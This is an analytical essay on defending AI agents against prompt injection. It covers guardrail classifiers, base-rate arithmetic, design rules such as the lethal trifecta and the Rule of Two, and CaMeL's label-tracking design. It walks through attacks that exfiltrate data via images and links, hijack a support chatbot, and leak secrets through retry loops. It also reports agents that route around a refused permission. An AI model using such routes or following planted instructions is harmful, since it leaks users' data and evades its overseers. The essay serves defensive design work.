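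A security boundary depends on its maker's commitment to fix breaches, so it matters whether the maker treats a bypass as a vulnerability. Microsoft rates prompt injections against AI systems by what they achieve. An injection that steals another user's data is rated critical if it needs no click from that user, and "important", one level lower, if it needs one. Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate it. An earlier version of its bounty rules typically offered no reward for injections that affect only the attacker.

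Under these rules, a hostile email that gets past Prompt Shields and does no harm counts as a missed detection but not a vulnerability. Microsoft's fixes follow the same logic. When the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route with a deterministic control, so that the leak would fail even if the injection went undetected.

Meta invites people to report weaknesses in Prompt Guard 2 and says it will look to include improvements in future versions. This is a much looser commitment than a promise to issue a security patch. Anthropic paid $95,000 during the test of its prototype, so it wants to hear about bypasses, but paying for reports doesn't make a classifier a security boundary.

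### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

Making attacks harder only helps if some attackers give up, and the published attack times look manageable. Four attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers got answers to all eight test questions with at least half the usual detail. Testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one. The one serious vulnerability in the production version took 30 hours to find. A criminal group could easily spend that long, and once one person has found a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort.

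The results of a bounty programme may also understate what experts can do. Testers in Anthropic's programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the classifiers. According to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Better automation would reduce that effort further.

The builders can reply that they don't need to deter everyone. Sharma and colleagues worry most about amateurs, who are probably the least able to find a jailbreak and cannot check the answers they get. Anthropic also told its testers which answers had passed, but a real attacker would not get that feedback. Once a jailbreak becomes public, Anthropic can add it to the training data, so copying it may not work for long. Sharma and colleagues expect new weaknesses to appear and want the classifiers to be used alongside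 rapid patching and monitoring.

None of these tests measured whether real attackers give up, but the reply is fairly convincing for chemical weapons, because the attacker needs many correct answers and each further request gives the provider another chance to notice. It is much less convincing for the email assistant. A prompt injection may need to work only once, the request can be as simple as forwarding a file, and the attacker needs no expertise to see that the file has arrived. Microsoft therefore tries to design its systems so that an injection that gets past the filters still can't do much harm, rather than relying on deterrence.

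## The case that guardrails create false confidence

Critics often compare AI guardrails to web application firewalls, which filter out requests to a website that look like attacks. In a talk at the security conference Black Hat 2025, David Brauchler of the consultancy NCC Group imagined that engineers had invented this firewall in 1991 and relied on it ever since, often as their only defence. Websites would have stayed vulnerable behind it, and Brauchler (2025) says in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that many developers now make the same mistake with AI. *Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the open-source software company Red Hat, says such firewalls can cover holes in applications that nobody can properly fix, but are at best a safety net for known attacks.

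Guardrail makers could accept most of this, since Brauchler himself calls guardrails a form of defence in depth. Sander Schulhoff goes further in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, writing that guardrails don't work and probably make their buyers overconfident. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, an early prompt-injection contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks.

The evidence that guardrails cause overconfidence comes from professional experience, not a survey of buyers. The critics also have a commercial interest, since NCC Group sells testing and Schulhoff's companies sell courses and testing. Still, some vendors agree with them. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns that guardrails alone create a false sense of security.

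### "It catches 99 per cent of attacks, so we are safe"

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, which sounds excellent.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

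Fewer than one in 100 flagged emails is an attack. Checking all the flagged emails at a minute each would take 168 hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent for even half of the flagged emails to be attacks.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that, for this reason, produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The developers still preferred extra alarms to missed attacks, which makes sense if analysts can review the alarms, but not if the filter deletes whatever it flags.

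The 99 per cent also depends on the test. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in one public benchmark and 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand inputs from the first benchmark. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which caught 97.5 per cent of the attacks in Meta's private test set, caught 10.4 per cent in the first benchmark and 69.4 per cent in AgentDojo.

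False alarm rates vary just as much, from zero to over 90 per cent of harmless tool outputs at the detectors' default settings. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change and would have interrupted about 60 per cent of harmless AgentDojo tasks.

Text about security is especially hard to classify. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) predicted that a translation service with an injection filter would refuse to translate his own article about injection. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that one detector flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related topics, even though its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.98 out of 1. For the detectors they trained themselves, no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent or less on such texts.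 They chose these texts to be difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary mail should be lower.

The attacks that get through are a bigger problem if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) calls a 95 per cent detection rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

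Real attempts are not independent, so the 63 per cent can be too high or too low. It can be too high when success rates differ between targets. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that the formula for independent attempts fits each jailbreaking prompt separately but usually not the average across prompts, because some prompts succeed much more easily than others. Suppose 10 per cent of attempts succeed against one assistant in ten, and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen assistant is only about 10 per cent.

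The figure can be too low because attackers learn, including from each other. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack one another's defences. After a successful attack, the targeted player used the same text on someone else within a week in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 0.72 per cent after a failed attack.

Layered defences are also weaker against attackers who learn. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) considers attackers for whom a defence, once broken, stays broken. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten, an attacker who has to beat all three afresh each time needs 1,000 attempts on average, while one who can work out how to beat each layer in turn and reuse what worked needs about 30.

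The same paper points to a good reply to the critics, which is that every attempt also gives the company a chance to catch the attacker. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, an attacker who makes 30 attempts has about a 4 per cent chance of going unnoticed. This works only if somebody can pick out the real attempts, which is unlikely among 10,000 false alarms. A low false-positive rate therefore improves security as well as convenience.

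In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) rejects the argument that AI developers should accept a failure rate and build in a margin of safety, as Victorian engineers did with unreliable iron. He says this doesn't work for security because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent that gets through. But many attackers send one copied email and move on, and against them a detector that stops 99 emails out of 100 does nearly everything its buyer hoped for. Willison wrote in 2022 that 95 per cent might be good enough for some applications. Schulhoff's blunter statements blur the difference between offering no guarantee and having no effect.

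### "The system prompt forbids it"

Models follow their system prompts most of the time, so a developer who writes "never reveal this file" and then asks for the file will usually see a refusal. This quick test is convincing, but it covers only one way of asking. An attacker can try others, and the model may respond differently to the same text on different occasions. In a 2024 update to his 2022 article, Willison notes that system prompts at first seemed to separate instructions from other text, as he had asked, but have not proved completely reliable.

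Schulhoff calls instructions of this kind the worst of all defences. He says they didn't work at all in his 2023 contest and that more recent findings to the contrary are wrong.

The defence did much better in a later test. In 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. Its system prompt barred it from revealing credentials, running commands or sending data elsewhere because of anything in an email. Nobody obtained the secret in about 6,000 attempts. Willison found this surprising and thought it fitted his impression that developers' training has made models much harder to attack with prompt injection. He still wouldn't rely on this protection where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

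Irarrázaval's challenge doesn't show how much the written rules contributed, since nobody ran the same attacks without them. David C thinks that clearly marking outside content can make injection harder, which seems a fair summary of what instructions can do. Instructions are easy to add, so a company might as well include them, but it shouldn't assume they make a forbidden action impossible.

### "We can patch it, as we did with SQL injection"

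SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless web application builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. In an attack called SQL injection, a malicious visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Willison named prompt injection after this attack because the two are similar, and an experienced web developer will naturally expect prompt injection to have a similar fix.

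Parameterised queries are the known fix for SQL injection. The application sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains. A developer can still forget to use this method, but it works every time it is used.

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. In his example, a recruitment tool asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, and the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently and they can enforce that difference, whereas a language model treats both as text to continue.

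He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is really asking. A language model can't reliably tell who is asking, so he recommends four ways of managing the risk that remains:

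- Developers and the people who answer for the risk should learn that no product will remove it.
- Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and limit the tools with ordinary software. A model that reads a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger.
- Developers can make attacks harder, but should beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.
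- Operators should log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give early warning.

If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model. He also worries that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself if companies build AI into most of their applications before they think about prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose owners had done little about the problem, and it took a decade of data leaks for habits to improve.

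Schulhoff says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". He cites Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant. Researchers reported an injection problem and Perplexity said it had fixed it, but the problem remained, and then the same thing happened again.

The slogan is true of the model but overstates the weakness of the application around it. Willison has listed many injection attacks on commercial products, and the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the route through which stolen data left. Like Microsoft's fix for the image leak, these repairs gave customers the protection they needed without changing the model, although an attacker could still look for another route.

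### "We red-team the model, add a guardrail, and the gap is closed"

Schulhoff describes how a typical guardrail sale might go, in an account he admits is somewhat speculative. A vendor red-teams a company's model, meaning it runs automated attacks to find weaknesses, and gets the model to produce hate speech or bad advice. The alarmed head of security asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail that supposedly catches almost everything. This looks like ordinary security work, in which a tester finds a flaw and someone fixes it.

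Schulhoff objects to both steps. Automated attacks succeed against every current model, so a successful attack reveals little about this company in particular. Vendors usually measure the guardrail on a fixed set of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, which makes it look more effective than it is. In a study he wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, attackers who adapted to each defence did far better than that defence's published results suggested. He also reports that people in the industry have complained to him about misleading tests and products that work properly only in English. These sources are anonymous, so a buyer should treat their complaints as questions to ask a vendor.

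His argument from the number of possible prompts is weaker. He calculates that GPT-5 can accept about 10^1,000,000 prompts, far too many to test, so a guardrail that stops 99 per cent of them still lets through an almost endless number of attacks. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and testers can estimate how often a guardrail works from a representative sample, just as a pollster can estimate the opinions of a large country from a thousand people. The size of the population barely affects the accuracy. The sample does have to resemble the population, though, and a fixed set of old attacks may look nothing like what the next attacker sends.

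Red Hat also notes that a filter has to be fast, so it is usually smaller and less capable than the model it protects. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the large model solves and the small one doesn't. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Anthropic's newer classifiers partly avoid this tradeoff by using a first-stage probe that takes little compute.

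Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows that a guardrail can pass a good test and still have a gap. Its "auto mode" guardrail uses a separate classifier to decide, before each action, whether the action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack it, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models. Later in August 2026, Willison reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, the model noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the model from doing so.

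Both results can be accurate, because the 720 attempts were prompt injections and Rehberger's attack was not. As Willison acknowledged after a reader pointed it out, the model in Rehberger's attack never follows an instruction from the attacker. It runs ordinary-looking code in a folder where the attacker has planted a file.

Auto mode is also good evidence against the claim that guardrails don't work. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to use Claude Code and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the actions they were asked to approve. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands. The study is Anthropic's own, but its result is plausible to anyone who has had to approve many prompts in a row. Willison still wants agents to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, but he accepts that auto mode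 is better than asking people to approve everything.

For most companies, Schulhoff recommends red-teaming the connections between the model and the rest of the software. For example, a tester might find that the assistant can read a folder it shouldn't. Someone can then correct the permission and confirm that this gap is closed.

### "Blocking offensive text protects our data"

Much of the public discussion of AI safety concerns chatbots that say terrible things, and many guardrails have categories such as hate and violence. A buyer can easily assume that a model that won't write abuse won't leak secrets either. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk around the end of 2023, Willison addressed this confusion by distinguishing moderation, which keeps a model from producing objectionable text, from security, which keeps an attacker from using it to steal data or misuse tools. A moderation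 failure leads to an embarrassing screenshot, which is less serious than the irreversible loss of private data when security fails.

Hate-speech filters don't stop most data theft, because most stolen data, such as passwords, isn't offensive. CSO, a magazine for security managers, described a case from Brauchler's talk in which NCC Group's testers extracted passwords from a customer's AI system. The customer had given the AI access to data from across the organisation without recording which users could see what. Brauchler told the magazine that customers who ask for stronger guardrails are in effect accepting an application with known vulnerabilities and hoping that nobody attacks it.

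The attack may also look harmless. Brauchler describes a shop chatbot that summarises customer reviews, where a criminal's review makes it buy a product instead. Blue41's *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* describes an assistant that sorts email by rules. An attacker added a bland remark about how to categorise the message, and the assistant applied the wrong rule. The remark was malicious only in that application. Blue41 sells a rival approach, which looks for unusual behaviour by agents, but the example supports its point well.

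A filter that checks the model's output for passwords or card numbers could help more. It would catch many accidental leaks, but an attacker could try to get around it by having the model encode the data first. In NCC Group's case, proper permissions would have kept the passwords out of the testers' reach whatever they asked the model.

### "Every chatbot needs a guardrail"

Schulhoff tells most companies not to worry much about jailbreaks and injections. He estimates that they will be no concern in 99 per cent of cases, but gives no data to support this. His advice to sort AI systems by the damage they can do is more useful.

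| System | Schulhoff's advice | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools or private data | No guardrail needed | The company wants to avoid embarrassment |
| Chatbot that looks things up in stored documents | Set permissions on the documents | Outsiders can add documents, or the chat can send data out |
| Agent that writes and runs code | Use a sandbox with no access to external data | The agent needs the internet or real passwords |
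| Agent that reads and sends email | Treat injection as a serious danger | Ordinary software limits what it can read or send |

He argues that a plain chatbot can be left unguarded because a user who tricks it into writing something vile could have got the same text from ChatGPT or another public service. Only the company that trains a model can do much to keep it from giving out dangerous information. This is compatible with Anthropic's argument for guarding its own models against questions about chemical weapons. It also means a furniture shop gains little by buying a second filter for the same purpose.

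Embarrassment does matter to some companies, though. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers got it to swear. An article quoted by Willison (2025) calls the episode "annoying rather than costly". A cheap filter for swearing might have been worthwhile there, even if it didn't stop every attempt. Schulhoff accepts that narrow guardrails, such as one that keeps a chatbot from discussing competitors, may have some use.

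He set stricter conditions in *The coming AI security crisis*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast. A chatbot needs no defence if it can reach only the data of the person using it, its actions can affect only that person, and users can't leave text for it to read later. Otherwise, the company should assume that a user can make the chatbot reveal any data it can reach and take any action it can take, in any order.

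These conditions exclude many systems that their owners would call simple chatbots. For example, a chatbot that answers questions from a shared folder doesn't meet them if a supplier can add a file to it. A chatbot can also leak data without an email tool. In the RedMonk interview, Willison explained that if the chat window loads images from other websites, the request for an image can carry private data to an attacker.

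The email assistant belongs in the last row of the table, and Schulhoff uses a very similar assistant as an example of a real danger. He recommends strict permissions for such systems. He also discusses CaMeL, a design that limits what an agent may do, and raises objections to it that he has since partly withdrawn.

In June 2026, Willison wrote about attackers who had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by politely asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. Meta had given the chatbot the power to take an account away from its owner, and the attackers didn't need a jailbreak to use it. A filter for offensive text would not have flagged the request.

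## The case for limiting what the system can do

The Instagram thieves could not change an account's email address themselves, so they got Meta's chatbot to do it, which made the chatbot a confused deputy. A better filter on what people typed might have caught some of the thieves. An account system that required the current owner to confirm each change would have stopped everyone who could not also pass as the owner, whatever they persuaded the chatbot to do.

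Many security researchers therefore look for guarantees in the ordinary software around the model. They assume that an attacker has already fooled the model and ask what damage is still possible. This approach can provide guarantees, but they are narrower than they first appear, and it makes agents less useful.

### Lowering the model's privileges

David C takes his rule about strangers' email from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The general rule is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This is easy to apply to a public chatbot, which only needs to see what the public may see.

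If the email assistant drops to a supplier's privileges when it reads the supplier's email, it can't fetch the contract or write to the manager, as the employee asked. A supplier can write to the company but can't open its document store or send mail from an employee's account.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) adopt a less restrictive principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the design must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. The agent can keep its privileges as long as the text can't control how it uses them. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it runs on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents can.

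### Removing one capability

Willison traces data theft to three combined capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can send its owner's data to an attacker. Removing any one of them blocks this route, whatever the attacker writes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Because the last property includes changing things, the rule also covers attacks that steal no data, such as deleting files. The Instagram chatbot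 seems to have had all three.

Meta applies the rule to an email bot much like the company's assistant. Each way of complying rules out some useful work.

| What the bot gives up | How | Work it can no longer do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Summarise a message from a new supplier |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real data | Compare the message with the contract |
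| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Answer a new customer |

The rule is a good first check on a design, but complying with it doesn't make an agent safe. Meta warns that an attacker could still put misinformation into the agent's answer. The table also depends heavily on what counts as "trusted", since a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a rule allowing the assistant to write only to company addresses prevents leaks but doesn't stop an attacker from having the assistant ask a coworker to approve something or ignore an alert.

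### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in terms of sources and sinks. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes harmful under that influence. Designers can easily overlook that web links are a sink. A link's address can carry private data to an attacker, just as an image request can.

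ChatGPT has a safeguard against this called Safe Url, which checks whether the exact address is already known to be public. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records public addresses, and the agent can load any of them automatically. For any other address, the agent must find another source or the user must approve the address after seeing a warning. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons for not relying on a list of reputable websites. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

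OpenAI aims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address of a page it opens. It does not promise that the page is truthful or free of hostile instructions. The guarantee depends on a judgement that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data, and an attacker could in principle still learn something from which of several public pages the agent opens. The check also interrupts harmless browsing, because ChatGPT requires confirmation for every link to websites that have opted out of OpenAI's catalogue.

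### Deciding what to do before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe designs that keep more capabilities but control how untrusted text can affect them. In the strictest of their six patterns, the action selector, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A furniture shop's chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text inside the order can't influence the model because the model never reads it. But a programmer has to anticipate every kind of request, and the model does little more than match requests to actions on the list.

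A second pattern, plan-then-execute, lets the model read the results of its tool calls, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another step, although it can change what the email says. The steps must also be specific, because a plan that allows the assistant to find and move files could still let an injection move confidential ones to a public drive.

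Map-reduce divides the reading among isolated copies of the model. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices gives each file to a separate copy, which may answer only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. The agent then emails the files marked yes to the accountants. A malicious file can cause a wrong yes and be sent with the invoices, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file. The pattern works well when the answer is short, which most summaries are not.

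### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to offer such protection for a wide range of tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, both explain how it works. The employee's request to compare the supplier's emails with the contract and send the result to her manager would go through five steps:

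1. A planning model receives her request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which searches the mailbox, fetches the contract, asks for a comparison and emails it to the manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees the emails or the contract.
3. For the comparison, the interpreter passes both texts to a quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the answer as a value that the program can pass on but the planning model can't read.
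4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

By the time the program is ready to send the email, the labels might look like this:

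| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's emails | Outside the company | All staff |
| Contract | Document store | The employee, her manager and the lawyers |
| Manager's address | Company directory | All staff |
| Comparison | Outside the company and the document store | The employee, her manager and the lawyers |

Suppose the mail policy requires that the recipient come from a trusted source and be allowed to read everything in the message. The manager meets both conditions, so the email goes out. If one of the supplier's emails contains an instruction to send the contract to a competitor, the quarantined model may well follow it. But that model has no email tool, and the program sends only one email, to the manager, so the attacker can corrupt only the comparison.

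The labels matter more if the employee asks the assistant to send the result to the address in the supplier's latest email. Even a plan the attacker hasn't altered then takes the recipient from untrusted text, so an attacker who controls the email controls the address. Willison proposed separating a planning model from a quarantined one in 2023, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his design. CaMeL labels the address as coming from outside the company, so the policy can block it or require the employee's approval.

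### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is meant to guarantee two things against an attacker who can only plant text in the data the assistant reads. The planted text can't add a tool call that the plan doesn't contain, and no value can reach a tool if the value's labels violate that tool's policy. Neither guarantee depends on recognising an attack, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

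Both guarantees have conditions. The employee's own request must not contain hostile text, which she could introduce by pasting from a website. Developers must label each source correctly and write a policy for every dangerous tool, and the interpreter must work as intended.

A user can also undo the first guarantee by accident. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, one of which tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. For this task, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could call any tool, with the file's contents determining which one. With the policies switched off, attacks on the task succeeded in two runs, although the separation of the two models should have prevented them. No attack succeeded in any completed banking run with the policies on.

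Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what it takes to stop them. In 97, the attacker needs an action that would not appear in a legitimate plan, so planning before reading is normally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, such as a payment, so the policies have to stop the attack. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that the policies work.

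A tougher test assumes the model has already followed the attacker's instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of another enforcement system, does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. It reports no successful data theft in any of AgentDojo's four areas. This is better evidence for a deterministic control than an ordinary attack test, where the control may get credit for attacks the model would have ignored anyway.

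### The cost in usefulness

CaMeL's makers write that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, in a passage quoted by Willison. Later reruns found that it left many tasks unfinished. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 but let a small share of attacks through. In the rerun by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL completed 37.5 per cent of the banking tasks with its policies on and 67 to 71 per cent with them off.

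Neither rerun settles how useful CaMeL is. *SecureClaw* promotes a rival system and had to adapt CaMeL's published code, and the 16 banking tasks are so few that each percentage has a margin of error of about 25 points. But both reruns found a large loss of usefulness, and it doesn't seem peculiar to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system that completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat with its policies off, but only 8 with them on. Its makers observed that many of the tasks required data flows that no secure policy would permit. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file from a stranger, the system should refuse, but the benchmark counts that refusal as a failure.

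The loss is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planner has to anticipate everything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that their plans needed an average of about 41 tool calls, against about five on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds, but 28 per cent on the first attempt. When several agents work together, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that protecting each agent separately causes a substantial loss and that extending the protection across all of them usually adds a smaller one.

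Some applications may lose little usefulness under these limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant seldom needs untrusted text to decide which actions to take or in what order, so it should work nearly as well if it plans before reading that text. A company can also deliberately allow a few exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent that may declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks, and across three models attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both successful attacks used an exception of this kind, so the extra usefulness came with some added risk.

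### Writing and maintaining the policies

Somebody has to decide who may read the contract, which addresses count as trusted and what happens when a supplier changes banks. The CaMeL paper lists this work among its main limitations. Willison writes that he is deeply nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, because he still finds them hard after two decades in application security. Simpler controls have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

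Individual policies can also miss rules about the whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident team approves. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a plan without an approval step might run for a long time before failing at the end. Their extension translates the plan into a mathematical model and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the extension sends that path back to the planner so the plan can be repaired. The check treats loops conservatively and may reject some safe plans.

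Their system can also translate plain-English rules into formal ones, which would save a lot of work. But it uses a language model for this, and a formal check doesn't help if the model translates a rule incorrectly, so someone still needs to read the formal rules.

A more modest approach keeps permissions small and temporary. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the model proposes an action, and a separate gateway allows it only with a signed permit. Each permit covers one kind of action on one resource, for a limited time and number of uses. A permit to send one email to one address is much easier to check than a policy for all email. But the permit doesn't protect the email's contents, and the system needs further checks against attackers who alter the details of an otherwise legitimate request.

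In many companies, the software's maker could write most of the rules, rather than users. Willison hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Defaults should work for common actions such as sending mail, but each company will still have to write its own rules about which suppliers may see which documents.

### False content that breaks no rule

The attacker can still lie. For example, a supplier's email might claim that the manager agreed to a higher price last week. The assistant includes the claim in its summary, and the manager pays too much even though every label is correct. Both successful attacks on the agent built by Garby and colleagues worked this way. The user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. CaMeL's threat model excludes this kind of attack.

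False content on a screen can also steer an agent whose plan has several branches. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. The plan allowed for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen, but attacks got past both checks. They conclude that defences against false on-screen content will necessarily be probabilistic, so guardrails are still needed inside a deterministic design.

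Defenders reply that such attacks do much less damage than a hijack that lets the attacker choose the agent's actions, because the attacker can only influence steps already in the plan. Defenders can also limit what each step can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to mislead some of its workers, so its software caps the refunds that any worker can give. The same cap works for an AI agent, even if nobody detects the lie. The cap should be low enough that the employer can afford to lose the money.

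### Errors in the code that enforces the rules

Limits enforced by ordinary software hold regardless of what the model outputs, but only if the software is correct. Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's tracking. One arises when a plan changes a value only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL marks the value as secret when the change happens but not when it doesn't, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret while still counting as public. Another is that the tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries failed plans. Whether a plan fails can depend on a secret, so repeated retries can leak the secret one bit at a time.

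Even a refusal can leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for a simplified agent that handles private notes, that an attacker who sees the full details of refused requests can learn about the notes. Seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless. Developers should therefore be careful about who can read detailed error messages.

An attacker could exploit some of these flaws only if the planning model wrote a suitable plan, which it may never do when given only an honest request. Still, the flaws show why it matters that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete.

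Defenders can fairly answer that these are bugs, which an engineer can find and fix for good. Garby and colleagues go further and prove their interpreter's tracking correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For plans without exceptions, the proof holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. It still depends on a developer having labelled the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

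Correct code may also block only one of several routes. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that respect a refused permission but look for another way to finish the task. This behaviour is often useful and involves no attacker. But if the company blocks email and forgets about shared folders, the agent may use the folders instead.

### People who approve everything

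Many of these designs leave the decision to a person when their rules don't settle it. The Rule of Two does so when an agent needs all three properties, Safe Url does so for unknown addresses, and CaMeL can do so for untrusted recipients. *Bounded Agents* measured its system's usefulness partly with simulated human approval, which doesn't account for real reviewers getting tired.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A study with planted dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of those commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

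Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because it showed a short command that ran a long hidden script.

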